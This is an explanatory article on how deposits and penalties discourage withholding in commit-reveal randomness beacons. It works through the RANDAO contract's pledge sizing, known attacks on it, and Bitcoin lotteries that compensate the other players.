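# Deposits and penalties as incentives for honest participation in decentralised randomness beacons

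## Commit-reveal randomness and the last revealer's choice

A randomness beacon is a service that regularly publishes random values which nobody should be able to predict or influence. Michael Rabin proposed the idea in 1983. His version was a satellite that would broadcast signed random integers to Earth at regular intervals, according to Bonneau, Bünz and colleagues in *Good things come to those who wait* (2025). Users would have to trust the satellite's owner. In a decentralised randomness beacon, each member of a group instead contributes a secret random number, and a public rule combines the contributions into one result. No single member is meant to control that result, but in the simplest designs a member who sees an unwelcome result coming can spoil or change it by staying silent. To discourage this, many designs require each participant to pay a deposit before the round starts, and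 take some or all of it if the participant stays silent or tampers.

The obvious use for a beacon is a lottery. NIST, the US standards agency, runs a beacon, and its project page, *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, lists other uses: picking which officials face a financial audit, assigning court cases to judges, and splitting patients into test and control groups for clinical trials. In all of these, outsiders need a way to check that nobody manipulated the draw. The best-known failure of a single-source generator is the Hot Lotto fraud. According to Verdict, the information security director of the US Multi-State Lottery Association rigged the number generator with hidden software and won the jackpot.

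A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies and extend one block at a time. It also needs random numbers, to choose who writes the next block. Christ, Nikolaenko and Bonneau, in *Leader Election from Randomness Beacons and Other Strategies*, describe the usual arrangement, in which time is divided into slots and one member of a registered set of validators gets the right to add a block in each slot. Block proposers earn rewards, so a validator who could bias the draw would collect more than a fair share.

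Blockchains also make deposits easy to enforce. A deposit is money that a participant locks in advance and gets back only after following the protocol. It is often held in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that runs as written whenever someone sends it a transaction. Nobody can withdraw money from the contract except under its rules. Slashing means automatically confiscating all or part of a deposit for a fault the protocol can detect.

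### Three parties and a sum

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol want a random digit. Each picks a digit from 0 to 9, all three announce at the same moment, and the last digit of the sum is the result. If at least one of them picks at random, independently of the others, the result is uniformly random, because adding a random digit to any fixed total makes every last digit equally likely. *SoK: Distributed Randomness Beacons* (Choi, Manoj and Bonneau, 2023) compares this to rock-paper-scissors, which also works only if everyone moves at once.

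Because messages take time to cross a network, Carol may receive Alice's 4 and Bob's 7 before she sends her own number. If she wants the result to be 2, she announces 1, which makes the sum 12 and its last digit 2. She could force any other digit just as easily.

The standard fix is a commitment, which hides a number until the sender reveals it and prevents her from revealing a different one. Commitments are usually made with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short string. Nobody can feasibly work out the input from the string, or find a different input that produces the same string. Carol can't hash her digit alone, because Alice could hash all ten digits and see which one matches. So Carol hashes the digit together with a long random string, or picks her number from a range too large to search.

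In a commit-reveal protocol, each party publishes a commitment to a number. Once all the commitments are in, the parties reveal their numbers, check them against the commitments and combine them. If Alice, Bob and Carol commit to 4, 7 and 5, and the result is the last digit of the sum, the result is 6. Carol may see Alice's and Bob's numbers before she reveals her own, but she can't switch to 1 to make the result 2, because 1 wouldn't match her commitment.

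Once Alice and Bob have revealed, Carol alone knows that revealing her 5 will make the result 6, and she can choose to keep quiet instead. In this last-revealer attack, a participant waits until all others have revealed, computes the result, and then decides whether to reveal. Deliberately not revealing a committed value is called withholding. Commitments have cut Carol's power from choosing any digit to choosing between the result with her number in it and whatever happens when her number is missing. Choi, Arun and colleagues (2023), in *Bicorn*, call this remaining power "one bit of bias" and point out that it survives even if the group expels the culprit from later runs.

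### What the choice is worth in a coin toss

The value of Carol's choice depends on what the group does about a missing number. Under the restart rule, if anyone withholds a number, the group voids the round and runs a new one. Under the skip rule, the group computes the result from the remaining numbers. *collaborative random number generation*, a 2015 mailing-list post, describes the skip rule as one where anyone who doesn't reveal "is passed over".

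Suppose the three parties toss a coin. Each commits to a long random number, and the coin is the last bit of the hash of all the revealed numbers. Carol has a side bet that pays her $100 on heads and nothing on tails. That $100 is the value at stake, which is the total an attacker gains, across everything that depends on the random result, if it comes out one way rather than another. If Carol plays honestly, she makes $50 on average.

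Suppose the group uses the restart rule and expels anyone who withholds. Half the time, Carol sees that the result will be heads and reveals. Otherwise she withholds, and the others toss again without her. Her chance of heads is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, which raises her average winnings to $75.

If the group lets her back in, or fails to recognise her under a new name, she can keep withholding until heads comes up. Bonneau (2025), in the slides for *Randomness beacons in theory and practice*, gives 1/*p* − 1 as the expected number of aborted rounds for an attacker who waits for an outcome of probability *p*. The outcome takes 1/*p* rounds to appear on average, and the attacker lets the last of those finish. That means one abort for heads and 999 for a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance, though the other players would presumably notice that many.

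Under the skip rule, Carol can compute both results before she decides whether to reveal. The hashes with and without her number behave like two independent coin tosses, so she fails only when both give tails, and her chance of heads is again 3/4. She withholds in only a quarter of rounds, when revealing gives tails and silence gives heads, so withholding always works. Under the restart rule with expulsion, she withholds in half of all rounds and still gets tails in half of those. This difference starts to matter once she loses a deposit each time she withholds.

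The combining rule also matters. Suppose each party contributed a single bit and the coin came up heads whenever the number of ones was odd. Carol would commit to a 1, because leaving out a 1 always flips the result. Under the skip rule, she would get heads in every round. Bonneau lists such sums as a poor way to combine contributions and recommends a hash.

An attacker who takes part under several names and holds the last *k* unopened commitments can reveal any subset of them under the skip rule, which lets her choose among 2^*k* candidate results. Under the restart rule with expulsion, each abort uses up at least one name, so she gets at most *k* + 1 attempts.

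| Names the attacker controls | Chance of heads, skip rule with a hash | Chance of heads, restart rule with expulsion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 93.8% |

### Silence and crashed computers

Carol's missing message looks the same to everyone else whether she disliked the result, lost her internet connection or had a power cut. Choi and colleagues stress that the last-revealer attack is indistinguishable from an honest participant going offline. The group therefore can't treat cheats differently from participants who were unlucky.

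The group could refuse to produce a number if a reveal is missing. In Bonneau's comparison of designs, biasing this version requires all the participants to act together, but any one of them can prevent a result by withholding a reveal. *Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) describes this as a trade-off between safety (resistance to manipulation) and liveness (the guarantee that a result arrives). Most applications need a number by some deadline, so the group has to produce one even when a reveal is missing, which lets a participant influence the result by staying silent.

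The restart rule lets an attacker bias the output even though every completed round is a fair draw. Syta, Jovanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Bias-Resistant Distributed Randomness*, distinguish between unbiased and unbiasable output. The output of a single successful run is unbiased, but it is not unbiasable, because in practice the protocol repeats until some output appears, and an attacker can discard the outputs she dislikes. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) calls this the "hit the reset button" attack.

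Ferreira, Zúquete and Bartolomeu (2026), in *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems*, built a lottery that always finishes without requiring deposits to discourage players from withholding their numbers. If a player doesn't reveal, the contract uses the player's commitment in place of the missing number. They argue that a silent player gains nothing from this, since neither the number nor the commitment can change after the entry phase. That isn't enough by itself, because the last player to reveal knows both values and could pick whichever gives the better result. The lottery prevents this by also using the hash of a block that does not yet exist when players choose whether to reveal, so no player can compute either result in time. But this gives some influence to whoever produces that block, and Ferreira and colleagues concede that a sufficiently influential block producer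 could leave out reveals or try to manipulate the hash.

### Bias and unpredictability, defined

Choi and colleagues call a beacon unbiasable if nobody with realistic computing power can distinguish rounds in which an attacker takes part from rounds in which everyone is honest, judging by their results, with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. This must hold even for someone who knows the attacker's plan, because an attacker might produce results that look random to the public but favour whoever holds a secret key. Carol's coin fails this test by a wide margin, since it lands heads 75% of the time instead of 50%. An unbiasable beacon must also be live, because honest rounds always end with a result and a missing one would reveal the attacker.

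Unpredictability concerns what an attacker knows before publication. Let Ω be the coming result, ℓ its length in bits, and *Y* any set of values that the attacker names in advance. The beacon is unpredictable if

Pr[Ω ∈ *Y*] ≤ |*Y*| / 2^ℓ + a negligible amount.

The set *Y* could be all values whose first bit is 1, so a beacon fails the definition if anyone can guess even one bit noticeably better than chance. The definition must also specify a time, because every result becomes predictable at some point before it is public. Between the last honest reveal and her own, only Carol knows Ω.

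Bonneau and colleagues observe that withholding a reveal leaves public evidence, while a coalition that learns the result early leaves none. A contract can therefore slash a participant's deposit for a missing reveal, but it has no evidence for penalising someone who bets with advance knowledge.

### Three answers to withholding

Better message protocols alone can't remove the problem. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that in any coin-tossing protocol with *r* rounds of messages, some attacker who controls half or more of the participants can bias the result by on the order of 1/*r*. More rounds shrink the bias but don't eliminate it, so designers add an assumption about money, time or honesty.

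Choi, Arun and colleagues sort the existing answers roughly as follows. A protocol can punish withholding with a financial penalty. It can make the missing value recoverable without the withholder, for example through commitments that anyone can force open with a long computation. Or it can rely on an honest majority, whose members hold shares of each secret and can jointly rebuild a missing one. The *SoK* survey divides the field into five families, with separate families for protocols in which only a committee contributes and for those that derive every result from one long-lived shared key. Bonneau and Nikolaenko (2022), writing for a16z crypto, note that an honest majority is a reasonable assumption for a small, vetted group but harder to count on when anyone can join under as many names as they like.

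The mildest punishment is damage to reputation. NIST's beacon format lets several beacons combine their outputs by commit-reveal. According to *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness*, it relies on reputation to deter the reset-button attack, because a beacon that often skips its output will come to look unreliable. Anonymous participants have no reputation to lose, so blockchain designs require a deposit with each commitment. The contract returns the deposit when participants reveal and keeps it if they never do.

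Bonneau says this approach is efficient and easy to implement, but lists three drawbacks. One is that participants have to lock up money for the length of the protocol, which Ferreira and colleagues regard as friction and financial risk for honest players.

The penalty must also be the same for innocent faults as for deliberate ones, because the contract can detect only that a message is missing. Choi and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this. Users of a blockchain bid for space in its blocks, so an attacker can try to push fees up until a victim's reveal misses the deadline and the victim loses the deposit.

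The hardest drawback to engineer away seems to be that nobody can reliably bound an attacker's gain when a beacon serves several uses. A deposit deters withholding only if losing it costs more than withholding earns, so whoever sets the deposit has to estimate that gain. In a single lottery, the jackpot limits it. A public beacon has no such limit, and NIST points out that its operator doesn't need to know who uses the published numbers. Anyone can open a betting market on tomorrow's value, which raises the potential gain without raising the deposits. Choi and colleagues therefore consider the economic assumption reasonable for a lottery but doubtful for a public beacon whose uses nobody knows in advance. The first question in Bonneau's flow chart for choosing a design is whether there is a clear economic model, and the chart leads to deposits only if the answer is yes.

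## The RANDAO contract and how large a pledge must be

RANDAO is a smart contract on Ethereum that sells random numbers to other contracts. Volunteers produce the numbers by commit-reveal, and each backs a commitment with a deposit, which the developers call a pledge. The code repository dates from April 2015, according to Ecosyste.ms' *RANDAO*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source software. (Ethereum's validators now run a beacon of the same name, with different rules and penalties.) The contract's developers published a worked example of how large the pledge should be and a way to cheat it, and the general condition for a sufficient deposit follows from their numbers.

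### One round of the contract

A round begins when another contract, the client, requests a random number, pays a fee and sets the size of the pledge. RANDAO's documentation describes the rest of the round as follows.

1. **Pledge and commit.** Anyone can join by sending the pledge in ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, along with the hash of a secret number. The suggested window is six blocks, or about 72 seconds. If several people send the same hash, the contract accepts only the first, and if too few people join, the round fails.
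2. **Reveal.** In a second window, each participant sends the secret number, and the contract checks it against the hash.
3. **Refund and bonus.** If every number has arrived, the contract combines them, returns the pledges and divides the clients' fees equally among the participants.
4. **Failed round.** If even one number is missing, there is no result. The contract confiscates the silent participant's pledge, divides it equally among those who did reveal, and refunds the clients' fees. A client that still needs a number waits for the next round.

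RANDAO therefore uses the restart rule.

Whoever produces a block can leave out a reveal they dislike, which would make an honest participant appear to have withheld it. To prevent this, the developers keep each window open for more than six blocks, since they believe nobody can produce six in a row. A miner (a block producer in Ethereum's original design) with a quarter of the network's computing power would produce six given blocks in a row about once in 4,000 attempts. A miner with half the power would do so once in 64.

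The code differs from the documentation in places. Qiita's *完全にrandomな数字を生み出すための smart contract RANDAO* (2018), a Japanese tutorial, reproduces the whole contract as of March 2018. That version has no minimum number of participants, so a sole participant can choose the result. It also returns every pledge if nobody reveals, which protects participants when the network fails for all of them. This exception weakens security only slightly, because a coalition that can keep everyone silent already controls every number in the round.

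### The 1,000-ether bet

The developers' example is a bet on whether the random number will be odd or even. The gambler, again called Carol, stakes 1,000 ETH on even, so she will either win or lose that amount. She also participates in the RANDAO round that will settle the bet, with a pledge of 2,000 ETH.

Everyone else reveals, and Carol works out that her number would make the result odd. If she reveals it, she loses 1,000 ETH. If she stays silent, the round fails and the bet carries over to the next one, a fair toss in which she breaks even on average. Silence therefore saves her 1,000 ETH on average but forfeits her 2,000 ETH pledge, so she does better to reveal.

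Now suppose Carol joins under two accounts, pledging 4,000 ETH in total, and Alice is the only other participant. When Carol sees an odd result coming, she reveals from her first account and stays silent on the second. The contract confiscates 2,000 ETH and splits it between Alice's account and Carol's first account, so Carol gets 1,000 ETH back. Her actual loss, the net penalty, is the confiscated deposit minus whatever she gets back through her other accounts. Here it is 1,000 ETH, the same amount she gains by withholding.

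The developers call this "a worthy try", although by their figures Carol only breaks even. With a third account she would make a profit, because two of her accounts would reveal and collect two thirds of the fine, leaving a net penalty of 667 ETH against the same gain of 1,000 ETH.

In general, let *d* be the pledge, *r* the number of accounts that share a confiscated pledge, and *a* the number of those that belong to the attacker. The net penalty is

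*D* = *d*(1 − *a*/*r*).

The table applies this to a pledge of 2,000 ETH when Carol withholds from one account and reveals from the rest. Withholding is profitable whenever the net penalty is below 1,000 ETH.

| Accounts from which Carol reveals | ETH she has to pledge | Net penalty with 1 honest participant | Net penalty with 9 honest participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
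| 1 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 667 | 1,636 |
| 9 | 20,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 18 | 38,000 | 105 | 667 |

A larger honest group makes the trick harder only because Carol needs more money at hand. She gets all but one of her pledges back a few minutes later, so she could borrow the money.

### Destroying the money or sharing it out

The developers propose confiscating the pledge without giving it to the other participants. If the contract destroys the money, Carol recovers none of it and *D* = *d*, however many accounts she has. They conclude that a pledge of 1,000 ETH is then enough for the 1,000 ETH bet, but Carol is indifferent at exactly 1,000, so the pledge should be slightly higher. The code that Qiita copied in 2018 still shares fines equally among the accounts that revealed, so that version does not include the remedy.

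Another suggestion in the RANDAO documentation is to give forfeited money to a charity or use it to fund RANDAO. The problem returns if the attacker is the recipient or can strike a deal with it. Chatterjee, Goharshady and Pourdamghani (2019) make this criticism of RANDAO in *Probabilistic Smart Contracts*, writing that fines go to the contract's owner, who could join a round and withhold at no cost. The 2018 code doesn't support this claim, since it records the founder's address but never pays anything to it. Their objection does apply to the suggestion of using fines to fund RANDAO.

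Sharing forfeited pledges also gives participants a reason to make each other fail. An attacker can bid up transaction fees to crowd out a victim's reveal, then collect part of the victim's pledge. In a round with three participants who each pledge 2,000 ETH, making one fail earns the other two 1,000 ETH each. Destroying the pledge removes this income, but sharing it compensates honest participants for a failed round, in which they would otherwise earn nothing because clients get their fees back.

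### How large the penalty has to be

Let *V* be the value at stake for the attacker, *p* the chance that a fresh draw wins, and *D* the net penalty. The attacker has seen everyone else's numbers and knows that they would lose by revealing their own.

Under the restart rule, withholding buys a new draw. The new draw wins with probability *p*, so it is worth *pV* on average, and it costs *D*. Withholding doesn't pay if

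*D* ≥ *pV*.

In the 1,000-ether bet, *V* is 2,000, because winning moves Carol from −1,000 to +1,000. With *p* = 1/2, the net penalty must be at least 1,000 ETH, which matches the developers' figure.

Carol might also withhold again if the new draw goes against her. Let *X* be her average profit from withholding until she wins. Each attempt costs *D* and wins *V* with probability *p*. If she loses, she faces the same choice again. So *X* = *pV* − *D* + (1 − *p*)*X*, which gives *X* = *V* − *D*/*p*. This is positive only if *D* is below *pV*, so the option to repeat doesn't change the deposit required, but it makes an inadequate deposit more profitable to exploit. At a net penalty of 500 ETH, Carol earns an average of 500 ETH by withholding once and 1,000 ETH by withholding until she wins.

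A backup slide by Bonneau gives a different formula for the restart rule, *d* > *U*(1 − *p*)/*p*, where *U* is the attacker's gain. The fraction appears to be upside down. On the slide's premise that the attacker expects 1/*p* − 1 aborts, the aborts cost *d*(1 − *p*)/*p* in total, which exceeds *U* when *d* > *Up*/(1 − *p*). The two versions agree for a coin toss, but for a one-in-a-thousand lottery ticket, the deposit must exceed 999 times the prize under the printed version and about a thousandth of the prize under the corrected one. The corrected version also fits Bonneau's comment on the slide that the method might be acceptable for low-probability events. It is somewhat stricter than *D* ≥ *pV*, because it makes cheating lose money, while *D* ≥ *pV* only ensures that cheating earns no more than honest play.

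Under the skip rule, the attacker withholds only when she already knows that silence wins. She gains the whole of *V* for certain, and the condition becomes

*D* ≥ *V*.

For Carol's bet, this doubles the necessary penalty to 2,000 ETH. The gap is much wider for unlikely prizes. If a ticket has one chance in a thousand of winning 100,000 ETH, a net penalty of 100 ETH is enough under the restart rule, while the skip rule requires 100,000 ETH. The skip rule gives the attacker fewer chances to cheat, but when she gets one she is sure to win, so the deposit has to outweigh that certain gain.

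Chatterjee and colleagues build a contract around the second condition. A client that requests a random bit declares an amount *v*, an upper limit on the harm it could suffer from a manipulated result. Every participant deposits *v*. If someone stays silent, the contract combines the remaining bits, marks the result as possibly manipulated, and pays the confiscated deposit to the client. The client thus receives either an untampered bit or compensation of at least *v*. (If nobody reveals at all, it gets a refund.)

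The fine goes to the client, so a participant who withholds cannot recover any of it through a second participant account. They could recover it, however, if they also control the client's account. For example, a casino could request the bit, bet against its customers, and secretly join as a participant. If it then withholds, it receives its own deposit back as compensation. The client therefore needs to be a contract that passes the money on to the customers.

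### Bets outside the contract

Both conditions depend on *V*, which grows with every bet on the result. Suppose ten betting contracts use the same RANDAO result, and Carol has bet 1,000 ETH on even in each. Then *V* is 20,000 ETH and *pV* is 10,000 ETH, five times the pledge that was comfortably enough for one bet.

RANDAO's pricing encourages clients to share a random number. The developers calculate that a number must cost 0.4 ETH if one client requests it, but only 0.04 ETH each if ten clients share it. Each extra client lowers the price each one pays and raises the value at stake, but the pledge stays the same. Chatterjee and colleagues object to such reuse, and their contract generates a new bit for every request. Even counting RANDAO's paying clients wouldn't reveal the full value at stake, because the 2018 code lets anyone read the finished number, whether or not they paid.

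Hidden side bets also increase *V*, and the people who place them don't need to be participants. Carol could offer to reimburse any participant's lost pledge and add a bonus for staying silent. Under the restart rule, only one participant has to accept. *V* is therefore the largest gain anyone could make from the result, including people who have never sent a transaction to the contract.

The value can also grow after the deposits are fixed. In the 2018 code, the first client sets the pledge when it opens the round, but other clients can join until the commit window closes. Some participants may already have committed at that pledge when later clients join.

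A lottery that keeps selling tickets has the same difficulty, and there the attacker can also raise *p* by buying more tickets. With a jackpot of 100,000 ETH, an attacker who holds 1% of the tickets gains 1,000 ETH on average from a new draw, or 10,000 ETH if she raises her share to 10%. A lottery can prevent this by closing ticket sales before anyone pledges, but that doesn't prevent side bets.

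The developers also propose a membership scheme. Members pay dues, and a member who breaches any RANDAO contract loses both the membership and the dues. A contract could then accept only members who have paid more than 1,000 ETH, which the developers say would leave nobody with a financial motive to attack. That seems too optimistic if one membership is valid in several contracts at once. A member who withholds in five contracts at the same time loses five pledges but only one set of dues, so the dues would have to cover the amount by which the total gain exceeds the five pledges.

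### The price of locked capital

Any participant might be the one who withholds, so each of them has to pledge the full amount. With *n* participants, the contract locks up *nd*. Ten participants who guard the 1,000-ether bet with pledges of 1,000 ETH tie up 10,000 ETH, five times the 2,000 in the pot. Twice as many participants would tie up twice as much. (In the Bitcoin lotteries of the next section, where a cheat has to compensate every other player, the total grows faster still.)

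Participants want a return on their pledges. RANDAO's developers aim for 0.001% per round. A round takes about three minutes, so there could be 20 an hour, and the return would come to 14.4% a month. A participant who pledges 1,000 ETH would earn 0.01 ETH per round. The developers add 0.03 ETH per participant for transaction costs, so a round with ten participants costs 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 ETH, a quarter of which is the return on pledges.

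Transaction prices have changed since then, but the capital cost is easy to recalculate. If participants want an annual return *i* and their money is locked for a fraction *T* of a year, a round costs *ndiT*. At 5% a year, locking 10,000 ETH costs about 0.003 ETH for three minutes and about 1.4 ETH for a day. Capital is therefore cheap for a service that runs round after round, but considerably more expensive for a lottery that collects pledges a day before the draw.

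The developers' price doesn't account for accidental failures to reveal. A participant who misses one reveal loses 1,000 ETH, equal to the target profit from 100,000 rounds, or about seven months of taking part in every round. Someone whose computer fails once in 10,000 rounds loses an average of 0.1 ETH per round, ten times the target profit.

If the contract shares out fines, equally reliable participants recover these losses from each other over time. Destroying the fines instead defeats the two-account trick, but the group then loses the money for good. Ten such participants would need another 1 ETH per round, which would raise the price from 0.4 ETH to 1.4 ETH.

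Transaction costs also rise with the number of participants, because each one must send messages to the contract. In *Gas-Efficient Decentralized Random Beacons*, Abidha, Barakbayeva and colleagues (2024) avoid this by having participants send their numbers directly to a dealer, who posts one short hash covering all of them. The cost per random number then stays constant, however many people take part. If a participant ignores a formal request for a number, the contract uses zero instead and destroys their deposit.

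This differs from an ordinary skip rule because the combined value then goes through a verifiable delay function (VDF), a computation that takes a set amount of sequential time but whose result is quick to check. Nobody can finish it while they can still choose to withhold their value. An attacker gains nothing by choosing between two unknown results, so the deposit no longer has to match the value at stake. Abidha and colleagues set the deposit to cover the transaction fees of disputes and provide some practical deterrence.

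### Cheating without staying silent

A deposit does not protect against an attacker who reveals on time. Revelry's *Rigging RANDAO* describes such an attack on the contract. RANDAO combines numbers by XOR, which compares them bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. A number XORed with itself gives zero, so two identical contributions cancel out.

Alice, an honest participant, commits to a number by submitting its hash. Bob submits the same hash as his own without knowing the number, and his accomplice Charlie commits to a number of his choice. Once Alice reveals her number, Bob reveals the same one, which matches his copied hash. Alice's and Bob's contributions cancel, so the result is Charlie's number. Against *h* honest participants, the attackers need *h* copies and one more account. Since everyone reveals, nobody loses a pledge, and the attackers also collect their share of the bonus.

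RANDAO's documentation contains a rule against duplicate hashes, but the code that Qiita copied in March 2018 only stops the same account from committing twice, so the attack would have worked. Revelry reports that the maintainers have since patched the repository to reject duplicates. In the contract by Chatterjee and colleagues, each participant instead hashes their account address and the request number together with the bit, which makes a copied hash useless to any other account.

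Participants can also weaken the result through laziness. Someone who submits the same number every round gets the same refund and bonus as someone who picks at random, and Chatterjee and colleagues point out that picking at random is slightly more work. This does no harm while at least one other participant picks at random. But if every other participant is predictable, an attacker can work out their total in advance, commit to the number that gives her the result she wants, and keep her pledge by revealing on time.

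In *Game-theoretic Randomness for Proof-of-Stake*, Cai and Goharshady (2023) distinguish honest participants, who follow the protocol, from reliable ones, who choose a uniformly random number. They note that RANDAO pays for honesty but only assumes that someone is reliable. They propose making part of the reward depend on a game in which predictable players lose.

The protocol sorts participants into pairs. Suppose Alice and Bob are a pair, and each picks 0, 1 or 2. If they pick the same number, Alice wins a point from Bob. If Bob's number is one higher than Alice's (counting 0 as one higher than 2), he wins a point from her. Otherwise, neither wins a point.

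If Bob picks 0 half the time and the other two numbers a quarter of the time each, Alice can pick 0 every round. She then wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time, for an average gain of a quarter of a point. If Bob picks *k* with probability *q*ₖ, Alice's average gain from picking *k* is *q*ₖ − *q*ₖ₊₁. Her three possible average gains add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all are zero, which happens only when Bob's three probabilities are equal. The same reasoning applies to Alice's choices, so the only equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing strategy, is for both to choose uniformly at random.

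Extra accounts don't help an attacker in this game. If she owns both members of a pair, her gains and losses cancel, and if she owns only one, her average gain is zero against a partner who picks at random.

A useful random number comes from a range much larger than three numbers, so two players would almost never pick equal or neighbouring ones. Cai and Goharshady deal with this by letting each player win over a wider band of differences. Playing a separate game for each bit, as Chatterjee and colleagues (including Goharshady) proposed in 2019, doesn't work. A player could toss one coin and use the result for every bit of a 32-bit number. Each game would look fair on its own, but the number would always be all zeros or all ones.

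The incentive is weaker than the theorem may suggest. Against a partner who picks at random, every strategy earns zero on average, even picking the same number every time. A lazy participant loses money only if the partner notices the habit and exploits it. The partner can do this because past numbers are public, but the points have to be worth enough to justify the effort.

The game also does not address withholding. Cai and Goharshady therefore require each participant to commit in a form that others can open by running a delay function, so a withheld number can still be recovered. They still require a deposit, set above the largest reward anyone could earn in the game.

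## Bitcoin lotteries that compensate the other players

RANDAO's volunteers produce a number that other people bet on. When the players of a lottery draw the number themselves, a player who goes silent harms the player who was about to win. In 2013 and 2014, two groups of cryptographers designed Bitcoin lotteries in which the silent player's deposit goes to the other players.

### A commitment with a deadline

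Bitcoin has no equivalent of an Ethereum contract that can manage a whole round. Each Bitcoin transaction pays out coins under a condition, and whoever meets it can spend them. The usual condition is a signature by the new owner, but Bitcoin's scripting language allows others, such as revealing a string with a particular hash. A transaction can also carry a time lock, which keeps it from taking effect before a set time.

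*Secure Multiparty Computations on Bitcoin* (Andrychowicz, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2013) combined these features into a timed commitment, in which the committer must reveal a secret by a deadline or pay a fine. For example, if Carol makes such a commitment to Alice with a deposit of two coins, she forfeits the coins unless she reveals her secret in time.

1. Carol publishes the hash of her secret in a transaction that locks up two coins. Either of two things unlocks them: Carol's signature together with the secret, or the signatures of both Carol and Alice.
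2. Carol writes a second transaction that pays the two coins to Alice, with a time lock set to the deadline. She signs it and sends it to Alice, who adds her own signature but can't use it yet. If Carol never sends it, Alice refuses to play.
3. Before the deadline, Carol takes her coins back with a transaction that contains the secret. All Bitcoin transactions are public, so Alice learns the secret too.
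4. If Carol hasn't done this by the deadline, Alice publishes the time-locked transaction and collects the two coins. Carol's own right to them doesn't lapse, so Alice has to act promptly.

In the two-player lottery, Alice and Carol each bet one coin and make a timed commitment to the other, using as their secret a random string of 128 or 129 bits. Alice wins if the two strings have the same length, and Carol wins if they don't. If the two hashes are identical, the players call the game off, which prevents the copying attack that worked on RANDAO. Otherwise, they pay both bets into a pot that only the winner can spend, and only by presenting both secrets. Until that payment is final, either player can still withdraw her bet, but neither knows yet who has won.

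Once the pot exists, if Carol loses, she can't recover her coin by staying silent. Her silence could still keep Alice from collecting, which Andrychowicz and colleagues think a player might do out of "sheer nastiness". She could also demand a ransom for her secret. The deposit protects Alice against both. If Carol stays silent, Alice's bet remains stuck in the pot, but Alice receives two coins from the deposit. She ends up one coin ahead, as if she had won, and Carol loses three coins.

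A deposit of one coin would be too small because it would only refund Alice's bet. Carol could reveal whenever Alice loses and stay silent whenever Alice wins. Alice would then lose a coin half the time and break even the other half.

### Why the deposits outgrow the jackpot

With three players and one-coin tickets, the jackpot is three coins. If Carol stays silent, neither Alice nor Bob can prove who won, so she has to pay each of them as if they had won. She therefore makes two timed commitments to the same secret, one to Alice and one to Bob, each backed by a three-coin deposit. Alice and Bob do the same. Each player deposits six coins, so the game locks up 18 coins in deposits and three in bets.

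In general, each of *n* players deposits *n* coins towards each of the other *n* − 1. Each player therefore deposits *n*(*n* − 1) coins, for a total of *n*²(*n* − 1), while the jackpot is only *n* coins.

| Players | Jackpot | Deposit per player | All deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 100 | 100 | 9,900 | 990,000 |

With ten times as many players, the jackpot is ten times as large, but the deposits total roughly a thousand times as much. Andrychowicz and colleagues, who ran the two-player version on the real Bitcoin network, consider the deposits acceptable for two or three players but not for larger groups.

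Most of this money is there to compensate the other players. Deterrence alone would require smaller deposits. Under the skip rule, destroying a silent player's deposit of *n* coins would cancel the gain from a jackpot of *n*, so ten players would lock up 100 coins instead of 900. But the rightful winner of a spoiled draw would receive nothing from a destroyed deposit.

Compensation also defeats the two-account trick that weakened RANDAO's shared pledges, because a separate deposit protects each player. If Carol holds nine of the ten tickets and one of her accounts stays silent, eight of its deposits go to her other accounts, but Alice still gets her full ten coins.

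The drawback is that an accident can cost an honest player far more than the ticket. In a ten-player game with one-coin tickets, someone whose computer crashes at the wrong moment forfeits 90 coins. As with RANDAO's shared pledges, the other players profit from the failure, each collecting the equivalent of a jackpot.

### Claim-or-refund

A timed commitment fines Carol if she doesn't reveal her secret in time. *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols* (Bentov and Kumaresan, 2014) uses a different building block, called claim-or-refund. Alice deposits coins that Carol can claim by publishing a specified secret. If Carol doesn't publish it in time, Alice gets the coins back. On Bitcoin, Alice publishes the deposit only after Carol has signed a time-locked refund, so Carol can't lock up the coins by refusing to sign.

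Bentov and Kumaresan point out that with timed commitments, if Alice commits first and Carol then drops out, Alice still has to reveal her secret or lose her deposit. This does harm only when the secret is valuable in itself rather than a fresh random number.

Suppose Alice and Carol each hold half of an answer, and neither half is useful alone. If each simply offered *q* coins for the other's half, Carol could wait for Alice's deposit, make none herself, and sell her half for *q* coins. Bentov and Kumaresan prevent this by having Alice's deposit pay Carol only if Carol publishes both halves. Carol then makes a deposit that Alice can claim by publishing Alice's half alone. Alice claims first, which gives Carol the missing half, and Carol publishes both halves to claim Alice's deposit. Both players now know the answer and have the same amount of money as before. If Carol stops once she has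 seen Alice's half, Alice keeps Carol's *q* coins and gets her own deposit back.

Bitcoin lotteries that compensate the other players are an example of fairness with penalties. This means that an honest player never pays a penalty, and that if someone learns the result and withholds it from the others, every honest player receives a sum agreed in advance. Honest players still aren't guaranteed to learn the result, because Cleve's theorem rules out complete fairness when most players may be dishonest.

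For a lottery, Bentov and Kumaresan set the penalty equal to the jackpot. The players first run a cryptographic protocol that draws a winner and gives each player one share of the result, which nobody can read without all the shares. The deposits for three players with one-coin tickets are as follows.

- Bob offers Alice three coins for her share.
- Carol offers Bob six coins for Alice's share and his own.
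- Alice and Bob each offer Carol one coin, the price of a ticket, for all three shares. Each also offers her another three coins, which she can claim only from a player who didn't win.

Alice reveals her share first and collects three coins from Bob. Bob then reveals his and collects six from Carol, so he is also three coins ahead. Carol now knows who won, but she is six coins behind. If she stays silent, Alice and Bob each keep a profit equal to the jackpot. If she reveals her share and Alice is the winner, Carol collects one coin from Alice and four from Bob. Alice ends up two coins ahead, and Bob and Carol each lose one coin, the price of a ticket.

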